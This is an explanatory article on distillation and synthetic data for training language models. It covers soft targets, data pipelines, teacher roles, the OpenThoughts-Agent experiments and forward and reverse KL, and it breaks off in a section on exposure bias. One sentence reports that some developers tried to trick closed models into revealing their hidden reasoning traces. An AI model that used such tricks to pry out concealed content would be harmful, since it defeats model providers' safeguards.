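# Distillation from frontier models in synthetic data pipelines

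## What synthetic data and distillation are

In language model training, synthetic data is text written wholly or partly by an AI model. The most common way to get good synthetic data is to generate it with a stronger model than the one being trained, which people in the field now call distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from its output is the student.

*Lecture 7*, from Lambert's course on language-model training, gives a deliberately broad definition of synthetic data: any training data that came at least partly from another AI model. This includes whole answers, questions that a model has reworded, labels recording which of two answers a model preferred, and a model's verdicts on whether a solution is correct. Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Stanford Alpaca, an early one from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the units in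 which models process text). OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

### How a language model learns

A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one: van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" 95 percent and spread the rest over tens of thousands of alternatives. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

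$$P(\text{passage}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

A model acquires most of its command of language during pretraining. Developers gather text, often trillions of tokens and much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the correct answer. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but is not yet much use for specific tasks. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions.

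Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer worth imitating. People once wrote most of those answers. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT, because strong models now write better answers than most human writers can supply at scale.

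Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and a verifier checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result, and is less useful for writing a eulogy or a business plan.

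### The two meanings of distillation

The term "distillation" predates today's chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* as the name for a method of shrinking classifiers, networks that sort images or sounds into fixed categories. Averaging the predictions of many networks is more accurate than using any one of them, but running them all for a large number of users takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could take over what such an ensemble had learned, and Hinton and colleagues offered a more general method.

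Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large network's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. The ratios among the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information about how the large network generalises. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a BMW puts nearly all its probability on "BMW", but it gives "garbage truck" a small share and "carrot" a much smaller one. An ordinary label discards this information because it assigns 1 to "BMW" and 0 to everything else.

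When those probabilities are minute, they have almost no effect on training. The remedy is a "temperature", $T$, that flattens the distribution. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each category, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they become roughly 70, 21 and 9 percent. The ranking is the same, but the student now gets a usable signal about the two wrong answers. The student trains at the higher temperature and returns to 1 afterwards.

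Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified most threes correctly, missing 133 of the 1,010 in the test set, and most of its errors came from a bias against answering "3". After they corrected this bias, it missed only 14, though that figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the size of the correction using test performance. The student had learned about threes only from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

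In a language model, the categories are tokens. The 2015 technique, now called knowledge distillation, therefore trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in a text. This requires access to those probabilities and, as Lambert points out, usually requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. That second requirement is one reason the technique works best within a single company's family of models.

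A developer who rents a proprietary teacher model over the internet usually gets only its text. If the teacher gave "Paris" a probability of 95 percent, the transcript contains the word "Paris" but not that probability or how the other 5 percent was distributed. Van Duijn and colleagues show that when the target at each position is a single sampled token, distillation reduces to ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. Training on a teacher's text instead of its probabilities predates chatbots. Lambert recounts that in 2016, Kim and Rush wanted a student to match a teacher's distribution over entire sentences. There were too many possible sentences for this to be tractable, so they had the teacher write one highly probable output and trained the student on it.

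In most current discussion, "distillation" means training a weaker model (the student) on text that a stronger model (the teacher) writes. For example, in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which compares the energy use of different distillation methods, the researchers kept the prompts of existing datasets (instructions, mathematics problems, programming tasks) but replaced the original answers with a teacher's. They ran the teacher once per dataset and reused its answers to train students of several sizes.

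Some synthetic data involves no distillation in this sense, because a model can write its own training data without a stronger model. In STaR, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on problems and then trains only on the attempts that reach the right answer.

### Generating, filtering and training

Methods for making synthetic data are hard to compare because their prompts, models and filters vary widely. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that most of them still fit a three-phase scheme: data generation, data filtration and data distillation.

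A developer who wants a small model to do arithmetic might start with seed prompts, such as a few thousand questions from school worksheets. In the generation phase, a teacher model answers each question, perhaps several times, and may write new questions modelled on the old ones. Havrilla and colleagues call the resulting dataset $\mathcal{D}_0$. In the filtration phase, a scoring function rates every item and the developer discards the poor ones. For arithmetic, a short program can redo the sums. The remaining items form a smaller dataset, $\mathcal{D}_0'$. In the distillation phase, the small model, called the student, trains on $\mathcal{D}_0'$. The developer can then repeat the cycle, optionally using the improved student as the generator.

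Filtering can remove most of the teacher's output. AlpaGasus, one of the projects in the survey, had ChatGPT grade the 52,000 examples in Alpaca and kept the roughly 9,000 with the highest grades. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers of a model trained on those examples to the answers of one trained on the full set. The judge was itself a language model, though, and the survey also notes that the model trained on the filtered set was worse at coding.

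Havrilla and colleagues call the third phase, training on the filtered data, "distillation" even when the generator and the student are the same model, so STaR also has a distillation phase under their scheme.

### Quality, diversity and complexity

To compare methods, the survey looks at the data that comes out of them, and describes it by three properties.

Quality is how correct a dataset is and how well it fits the task in hand. It often starts as a score for each example. Where a question has a definite answer, the simplest score, $Q_\Omega(\omega)$, is 1 if example $\omega$ reaches that answer and 0 if it does not. The quality of a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with $n$ examples is then the average:

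$$Q(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\omega \in \mathcal{D}} Q_\Omega(\omega)$$

Diversity is how wide a range of examples a dataset covers and how much those examples differ from one another. A highly diverse dataset would spread evenly over the whole space of possible examples. Unlike quality, diversity is hard to define for a single example, because a question is repetitive only if the dataset contains others like it.

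Complexity is how difficult the examples are, or how many separate pieces of knowledge each one combines. Havrilla and colleagues define it as the size of an example under some fixed way of representing it, and again average over the dataset. For arithmetic, one such size is the number of operations in a question. Three small sets of questions show how the properties come apart:

| Questions and answers | Quality: share correct | Diversity: kinds of operation | Complexity: operations per question |
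|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7; 6 + 2 = 8; 5 + 4 = 9; 8 + 3 = 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7; 12 − 5 = 7; 6 × 2 = 12; 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 15; 1 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 16; 7 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 14; 6 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The one wrong sum, 8 + 3 = 12, lowers the top set's quality by a quarter. A student trained on the bottom set would see correct examples of longer sums but no division.

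These counts are crude, and so are many of the measures in real use. A score that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning. Diversity measures that compare wording can miss that two differently phrased problems need the same skill. The survey found that no single measure works everywhere and that the best predictor of a student's performance depends on the task. Its broad reading of the evidence is that quality mostly helps a student on problems like those in its training data, diversity helps it on unfamiliar ones, and complexity helps with both until the material gets too hard. Quality and diversity also tend to trade off against each other.

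### What most pipelines rely on

Havrilla and colleagues sorted published methods by these properties and found that most used quite simple means. Quality often came from sampling a large state-of-the-art model, and diversity from starting with a large set of seed prompts. Many methods did not explicitly consider complexity. They add that a strong teacher and many seed prompts could work without filtering, as long as the teacher produced enough good answers.

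There were exceptions to each point. Self-Instruct grew a dataset of instructions from fewer than 500 seeds by feeding the model's new instructions back in as examples and removing those that were poor or too similar. WizardLM addressed complexity by having GPT-4 rewrite existing instructions step by step into harder ones, and also into easier ones.

The survey dates from December 2024 and covers published research, but companies seldom disclose their full training recipes. Practice has also partly changed since then, including a return to matching probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers have used new forms of knowledge distillation.

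Difficulty also gets more attention, partly because of RLVR, which trains a model on the contrast between its successful and failed attempts. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Such problems are easy to produce by accident. *SPARQ* (2025) measured the solve rate (the share of a given model's attempts that succeed) of synthetic reasoning problems and found that it was either 0 or 1 for the vast majority.

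Filtering can remove those problems, but it cannot supply the missing ones. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) therefore starts with problems the student fails to solve and uses their verified solutions as specifications for new problems. A judge checks that each new problem requires the same essential reasoning steps, combined in the same way, and is not just the old problem with different numbers. In the simple form of this approach, a strong teacher still writes the new problems, given the hard problem and its solution.

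## What the teacher does in a data pipeline, and why a strong one is used

Writing new problems, as in MagicBeanStalk, is only one of the things a teacher can do. Lambert points out that model output now feeds every step of post-training (all the training that comes after pretraining), and many developers use it in pretraining too. Most of this work falls into six jobs:

| Job | What the teacher receives | What it produces |
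|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | An existing question or instruction | An answer |
| Inventing prompts | A few example tasks | New tasks, often with answers |
| Writing reasoning traces | A problem | Step-by-step working and a final answer |
| Acting in a software environment | A task and a computer to do it on | A record of commands and their results |
| Rewriting web text | A web page | The same content in another form |
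| Grading | One example, or two answers to compare | A score or a preference |

### From answering questions to using a computer

The teacher's simplest job is to answer existing prompts. For Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, the developers collected ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online and trained Meta's LLaMA model on ChatGPT's replies. The prompts in such a dataset are realistic because real users wrote them, but the developer can only have as many as people supply.

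A teacher that invents prompts removes that limit. Havrilla and colleagues describe the dataset Unnatural Instructions, for which researchers showed a model three example tasks and asked for a fourth. Using five different sets of three examples, the model produced 64,000 combinations of instruction, input and output. For TinyGSM, researchers had a model write millions of word problems in the style of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions, along with solutions in code. They removed only the items whose code had invalid syntax. A small model trained on the rest still solved nearly 70 percent of GSM8K at the first attempt, and adding a second small model to pick the best of several solutions raised the score by about 12 points.

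For a reasoning trace, the teacher also writes out how it gets to the answer. Asked for 17 × 6, it might write that 10 × 6 is 60, that 7 × 6 is 42, and that the total is 102. Orca, a Microsoft model from 2023, trained on such explanations from GPT-4. Current reasoning models write far longer traces, but Lambert notes that the companies behind closed models stopped returning them in full. Developers therefore turned more often to open-weight teachers, since anyone can download their parameters and record their traces. Some also tried to trick closed models into revealing the hidden traces, a practice Lambert calls controversial.

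An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software. To make training data for one, a developer gives the teacher a task, such as fixing a bug, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. The teacher issues a command, the sandbox returns the result, and this repeats until the teacher stops. The full record is called a trajectory, and the student trains on it much as it would on a written answer.

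Models also supply many of the tasks and simulated environments in which agents practise. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot AI's report on its trillion-parameter model, describes a large-scale pipeline for agentic data as a highlight of post-training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) considers this report alongside those on Qwen3, LongCat, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2, and concludes that synthetic data is the core of reinforcement learning for agents in all five. None of the five developers released their datasets or described in detail how they made them.

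The teacher writes the least when its job is grading, as ChatGPT's was for AlpaGasus. When there is too much text for a large model to grade, the developer can have it grade a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, learned from scores of 0 to 5 given by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A grader does not have to be stronger than the student. According to Kimi's page on K2, the model acts as its own critic on work with no checkable answer, such as a research report, and its attempts at checkable tasks are used to keep improving the critic's accuracy.

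### How the datasets grew

In Self-Instruct, a model wrote its own training data. A few months later, Stanford's Alpaca team used the same method with a stronger OpenAI model as the teacher, and trained LLaMA on the resulting 52,000 prompts. Orca then added explanations, and Microsoft's phi models brought teacher-written text into pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports that the early phi models had fewer than two billion parameters but beat models up to ten times larger. Tülu 3 reached about a million prompts in 2024, and OpenThoughts 3 had slightly more in 2025.

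Most of the recent growth in these datasets has come from longer responses, which prompt counts don't measure. Dividing Lambert's approximate token totals by the number of prompts gives about 190 tokens per prompt for Alpaca, 500 for Tülu 3 and 8,300 for OpenThoughts 3. OpenThoughts 3 is a reasoning dataset, so its teacher wrote a long trace where the teacher for an earlier dataset would have written a paragraph or two.

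Pretraining takes far more data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters for which DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, roughly 800 times the size of OpenThoughts 3. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rewritten web text, and another 800 billion were code. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, a mix of synthetic and ordinary data.

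### Rewriting the web for pretraining

Developers turned to synthetic pretraining text because they were running short of good web pages, and repeating the same pages helps less than adding new ones. In a small test reported in *BeyondWeb*, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text averaged 46.2 percent on a set of benchmarks, while one trained twice on 10 billion tokens averaged 45.5 percent.

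*BeyondWeb* distinguishes two ways of making more text. In the generator-driven approach, a large teacher model writes new documents from what it already knows. Cosmopedia, for example, contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the open-weight model Mixtral wrote on chosen topics. This approach is expensive, and the teacher can leave gaps or make things up. In source rephrasing, the teacher rewrites a real web page, perhaps as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the teacher needs to know much less.

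Rephrasing had become the more common approach by 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project applied it to two trillion tokens. Breunig (2025), in *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance*, explains that Moonshot rephrased the "knowledge" portion of its corpus up to twice, in varied styles. Moonshot rewrote long documents in chunks, using the previous chunk's rewrite as a reference. K2 was therefore trained on several wordings of the same fact instead of repeats of the same sentence. The approach also works for code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists summaries of existing programs, translations between programming languages, tests and commit messages (short descriptions of a change).

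DatologyAI tested whether synthetic text helps because it passes on the teacher's knowledge. It compared Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages, which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote from a three-sentence prompt. Students trained on an equal mix of web text and summaries averaged 46.7 percent, against 47.1 for Cosmopedia and 45.5 for web text alone. Most of Cosmopedia's benefit was therefore available just from putting existing information into fewer words. DatologyAI's own BeyondWeb data reached 50.4, though the company has a commercial interest in that result.

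The most systematic measurements come from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, a group based mainly at Hugging Face. They rewrote web pages using many combinations of prompt and teacher. For each combination, they trained a student from scratch, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text. They averaged each student's scores on 12 benchmarks.

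DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset tested, gave an average score of 13.77. All the scores are low because the students were small and trained briefly. Most existing rewriting prompts did no better, but one that turned pages into varied questions and answers reached 14.58. The group's own dataset, FinePhrase, reached its highest score, 17.18, when the teacher rewrote each page as a table followed by a question and answer.

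Some of that gain may come from the data's format matching that of the tests. In an earlier comparison, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by 18.7 points but slightly lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks more like the benchmark. They also found that students trained on rewritten text alone did worse than those trained on the mixture.

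A stronger teacher made almost no difference. Niklaus and colleagues gave the same prompt, which turns a page into a mathematics problem, to five sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Teacher's parameters | Score of 1.2-billion-parameter student | Score of 6.2-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
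| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Repeated runs varied by up to about half a point, so most of the differences above 1 billion parameters are close to noise. For the larger student, a teacher one sixth of its size was as useful as one more than four times its size. With a complicated prompt that asks the teacher to plan before rewriting, however, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 1-billion one by almost a point. DatologyAI likewise found little benefit from teachers above 3 billion parameters.

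A small teacher uses much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). REWIRE, an earlier project, took about 352,000 GPU-hours to generate 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Why developers pay for a strong teacher

For the other jobs, the teacher usually has to supply something that is not already in its input, such as a correct solution. The usual alternative is to pay people. Lambert estimates that a person's judgement of which of two answers is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Writing a full answer takes a person longer than comparing two, so the price gap is probably at least as wide for written answers. Models are also much faster, so a team can test an idea and revise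 its data without waiting for people to do more work.

Lambert judges that a teacher must be at about the level of GPT-4 to write or supervise post-training data reliably, and that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell short. Alpaca used a teacher older than GPT-4, and AlpaGasus improved on Alpaca by discarding more than 80 percent of its data, which suggests that the teacher was usable but unreliable. The threshold also depends on the task, since billion-parameter models have successfully rewritten web pages.

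Reliability matters because it can substitute for filtering out wrong answers. Suppose a strong teacher answers 90 percent of questions correctly and costs 10 cents per answer, while a weak teacher answers 30 percent correctly and costs 1 cent. If the developer trains on every answer, 10 percent of the strong teacher's data is wrong, compared with 70 percent of the weak teacher's.

Now add a perfect verifier that costs nothing to run. Both datasets become entirely correct, and the only remaining difference is how many answers the developer must buy. If a teacher is right with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to get one correct answer. With $c$ as the price of an answer and $v$ as the cost of checking it, the expected cost of each answer kept is:

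$$\text{cost per kept answer} = \frac{c + v}{p}$$

| | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data without a filter | 10% | 70% |
| Answers bought per answer kept, perfect verifier | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Cost per answer kept, perfect and free verifier | 11.1 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Wrong data if the verifier passes one wrong answer in ten | 1.1% | 18.9% |

If checking is free and perfect, the strong teacher costs more than three times as much as the weak one for the same result. It would be the better buy only if its price were less than three times the weak teacher's.

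In practice, checking costs money and misses some errors. If each check costs more than 3.5 cents, perhaps because it runs a large program, the strong teacher becomes cheaper because it needs fewer checks. If the verifier accepts one in ten wrong answers, nearly a fifth of the weak teacher's filtered data will be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the weak teacher has a 30 percent chance of solving every question. If it instead always solved the easiest 30 percent and never solved the rest, sampling more answers would add nothing, and the filtered dataset would contain only easy questions. A strong teacher is therefore most valuable on problems that weaker models cannot solve at all, and on work that is expensive to check, such as advice or essays. It has only a small advantage on problems that a cheap model sometimes solves and a short program can check.

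### OpenThoughts-Agent, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough detail to show how much each part of a modern pipeline contributes. OpenThoughts-Agent, a successor to OpenThoughts 3, is an exception. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report more than 100 controlled experiments they ran while building an open dataset of tasks and trajectories for agents that write code and use the command line.

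The pipeline has six stages. The developers choose sources of tasks, decide how to mix them, optionally have a model rewrite the tasks, filter the tasks, have a teacher carry them out, and filter the resulting trajectories. At each stage, they made a separate dataset of 10,000 trajectories for every option and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on each. The teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, except when they were testing different teachers.

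They tested each student on three benchmarks. One was a set of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems in software projects. Another was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks in areas from security to biology, and the third was an easier set of 100 tasks in the same style. Because the scores fell in different ranges, the team ranked options by z-score, meaning how many standard deviations an option lay above or below the average for its stage. This gave each benchmark equal weight. The range of scores at each stage on the two better-known benchmarks was:

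| Stage | Options compared | SWE-Bench subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing task sources | 95 | 0.0–32.3% | 0.4–10.9% |
| Mixing sources | 6 | 20.3–30.7% | 4.1–8.6% |
| Rewriting tasks | 7 | 10.7–24.3% | 5.6–9.7% |
| Filtering tasks | 5 | 19.7–22.7% | 7.9–10.9% |
| Choosing the teacher | 5 | 21.7–33.3% | 3.8–8.6% |
| Filtering trajectories | 3 | 23.0–29.0% | 10.5–11.6% |

The standard error of most scores was between one and two points, so small differences mean little.

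The choice of tasks mattered most. The best source overall was SWE-Smith, a collection of synthetic bug-fixing tasks, which raised the student, Qwen3-8B, from 5.3 percent to 32.3 percent on the SWE-Bench subset. The worst source lowered its score to zero. Even good sources were specialised. Questions from SuperUser, a forum about using computers, gave the best result on Terminal-Bench but only 13.3 percent on the SWE-Bench subset. Mixing the top four sources produced a more balanced student than using SWE-Smith alone.

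At this size, filtering the tasks reliably helped, but having a model rewrite them, for example by making them harder or adding constraints, did not. The team had GPT-5 attempt the tasks and kept those that drew the longest responses, on the theory that these were harder. This selection averaged 17.4 percent over the three benchmarks, compared with 14.1 percent for a random selection. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, averaging 16.0 percent.

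At the last stage, the best filter removed every trajectory with fewer than five turns, where a turn is one step of the exchange between teacher and sandbox. Longer trajectories contain more text to learn from, so Raoof and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. The filtered data still gave better results, 24.7 percent versus 19.3 percent on the SWE-Bench subset. None of the three filters they compared at this stage checks whether the teacher completed the task, so the pipeline depends heavily on the teacher being reliable.

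Some of these findings changed when the team scaled up from 10,000 trajectories to 100,000. Having the teacher repeat the same tasks stopped helping after about 31,600 trajectories, apparently because there were too few tasks. One of the four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions. Rewriting those into more than 21,000 versions of the same problems kept scores rising. The team therefore included rewriting in the final recipe, although it had looked useless in the small experiments.

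### Whether the teacher is the dominant factor

Most published pipelines sample from a strong model, but the OpenThoughts-Agent results suggest that the teacher is not the main thing separating good datasets from bad ones. The choice of task source changed the score on the SWE-Bench subset by 32 points, while the choice of teacher changed it by 12. Of the five models compared as teachers, the one with the best benchmark scores was the worst teacher.

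But this comparison is uneven, because the team tried 95 sources, including some that had little to do with the benchmarks, such as puzzles and mathematics problems, while all five teachers were strong models. A fairer comparison uses only the five best sources. Their averages over the three benchmarks range from 13.3 to 18.8 percent, a spread of 5.5 points, while the five teachers' averages range from 11.9 to 18.6 percent, a spread of 6.7 points. Among good options, the choice of source and the choice of teacher matter about equally on average, although the source still matters more on the SWE-Bench subset. The experiments also don't measure how much a strong teacher adds over a weak one, because the team tested no weak models.

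Two of the four task sources in the final mix came from human forums and two were synthetic, so the importance of tasks does not mean that people matter more than models at that stage. A source's value also depends on how the student uses it. Pymethods2test, a set of short programming problems, ranked 85th of 95 sources when the student imitated the teacher's trajectories. It ranked first of eight in a separate reinforcement learning test, where a student already trained on a teacher's trajectories made its own attempts.

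Developers can also build a strong model without distilling from another company's. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, "without distillation from third-party models", and that the model scored 97 percent on the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. That wording does not rule out distillation from Microsoft's own models, and few developers have Microsoft's resources.

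## How a student learns from a teacher's output

Training on a teacher's output adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from a target. Distillation methods differ mainly in which model writes the training text and in how the loss compares the two models' probabilities. In ordinary SFT on synthetic data, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it. In the on-policy methods that many developers adopted in 2026, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

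### Matching probabilities

Suppose two models receive the request "Name a city in France", and their vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "Lyon" 0.49 and "Berlin" 0.01. Let $q(k)$ be the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p(k)$ the student's. Knowledge distillation minimises the cross-entropy between them:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$$

The term $-\log p(k)$ grows as the student's probability for a token shrinks, and the loss weights it by the teacher's probability for that token. The teacher gives "Lyon" a higher probability than "Berlin", so the student's loss rises a lot if it gives "Lyon" almost no probability and only a little if it does the same for "Berlin".

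A real answer has many tokens, so the full loss adds up the cross-entropy at every position. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of $J$ tokens, it is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Adding and subtracting the teacher's own log-probabilities splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = \underbrace{-\sum_k q(k)\log q(k)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

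The entropy $H(q)$ measures the uncertainty in the teacher's distribution. Training the student cannot change it, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In the example, using natural logarithms, the teacher's entropy is 0.74. A student with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has a cross-entropy of 1.09. The difference, 0.35, is the divergence that training can remove.

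### Learning from text alone

Matching the teacher's distribution over whole outputs, as Kim and Rush wanted to do, would mean summing over $10^{50}$ possibilities for just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Lambert shows that their approximation treats the teacher as if it gave all its probability to one output, $\hat{y}$. Beam search, a procedure that extends several promising beginnings at once, finds that output:

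$$-\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_{j}\log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary SFT loss on $\hat{y}$.

The approximation becomes exact on average if the developer samples from the teacher instead of searching for its most likely output. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution $q$. SFT on that text therefore minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ even though the developer never sees $q$.

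A developer who has only the teacher's transcript loses precision. Cross-entropy training changes each token's raw score in proportion to $q(k) - p(k)$, where $q$ is the target probability and $p$ is the student's. For the student at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, training on the teacher's probabilities gives +0.16 for "Paris", +0.16 for "Lyon" and −0.32 for "Berlin". Training on a transcript in which the teacher answered "Paris" gives +0.66, −0.33 and −0.33. This lowers the score for "Lyon" as much as the score for "Berlin", although the teacher gave "Lyon" almost the same probability as "Paris".

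Other transcripts in which the teacher answered "Lyon" would correct this. But in long reasoning traces, the same prefix almost never occurs twice, so the student has to estimate the teacher's output probabilities from many similar contexts.

Developers usually cannot access a closed teacher's hidden reasoning trace, so the student has to learn from the teacher's visible output. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) presents a method for this situation in which the teacher writes a brief solution and then expands it, and the student learns from the resulting text.

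Open weights don't always solve the problem, because the teacher and student may have different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The two models then assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so a loss cannot compare their predictions position by position. Training on the teacher's text avoids this because the student's tokenizer can split the text again.

### Forward and reverse KL

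KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the teacher first, is the forward direction. The reverse direction puts the student first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

Both are zero for a perfect match. They differ in how they rank imperfect students, which matters when a student is too small to copy its teacher or has not finished training. Here are two such students for the same teacher:

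| | Paris | Lyon | Berlin | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Student A has the lower forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. B's low probability on "Lyon" adds $0.49 \times \ln 49$, or about 1.91, to its forward KL, though smaller terms bring the total down. Student B has the lower reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability. A puts a third of its probability on "Berlin", and that alone adds about 1.15 to its reverse KL. B's low probability on "Lyon" contributes almost nothing here, because B hardly ever writes "Lyon".

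Forward KL favours a student (A) that covers everything the teacher might write, even if it also produces some things the teacher wouldn't. Reverse KL favours a student (B) that settles on a single good answer. B is clearly better for a user who wants a correct city, because A is wrong a third of the time, but it is nearly useless for a user who wants variety.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows the same trade-off in real models. Reverse KL gave students higher average accuracy whichever model wrote the training text, but it also made their answers less varied. This was a handicap in later reinforcement learning, which has little to learn from when a model's attempts are all alike. In one comparison on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, reinforcement learning lowered the accuracy of a student distilled with reverse KL from about 45 percent to 36, while it raised the accuracy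 of one distilled with forward KL from about 40 percent to 45.

A developer with access to enough of the teacher's probabilities can compute the KL in either direction on any text. The direction is often described as a consequence of who writes the text, because averaging over the student's samples naturally gives the reverse form. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, instead describes training with forward KL on text the student wrote. The loss uses the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position and lumps the rest into one category.

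### The mismatch between training and use

A student trained on teacher-written text learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it drops a minus sign in the second line of a calculation, a mistake the teacher would never make, it is in a situation that its training data did not cover and is more likely to go wrong again. This problem is called exposure bias.

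Ross and colleagues analysed the same problem in 2011 for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. A simplified version of their argument shows why length matters. Suppose the student departs from the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and in the worst case never recovers. A departure at step $t$ of a text with $L$ steps spoils all the remaining $L - t + 1$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most:

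$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\epsilon\,(L-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon L(L+1)}{2}$$

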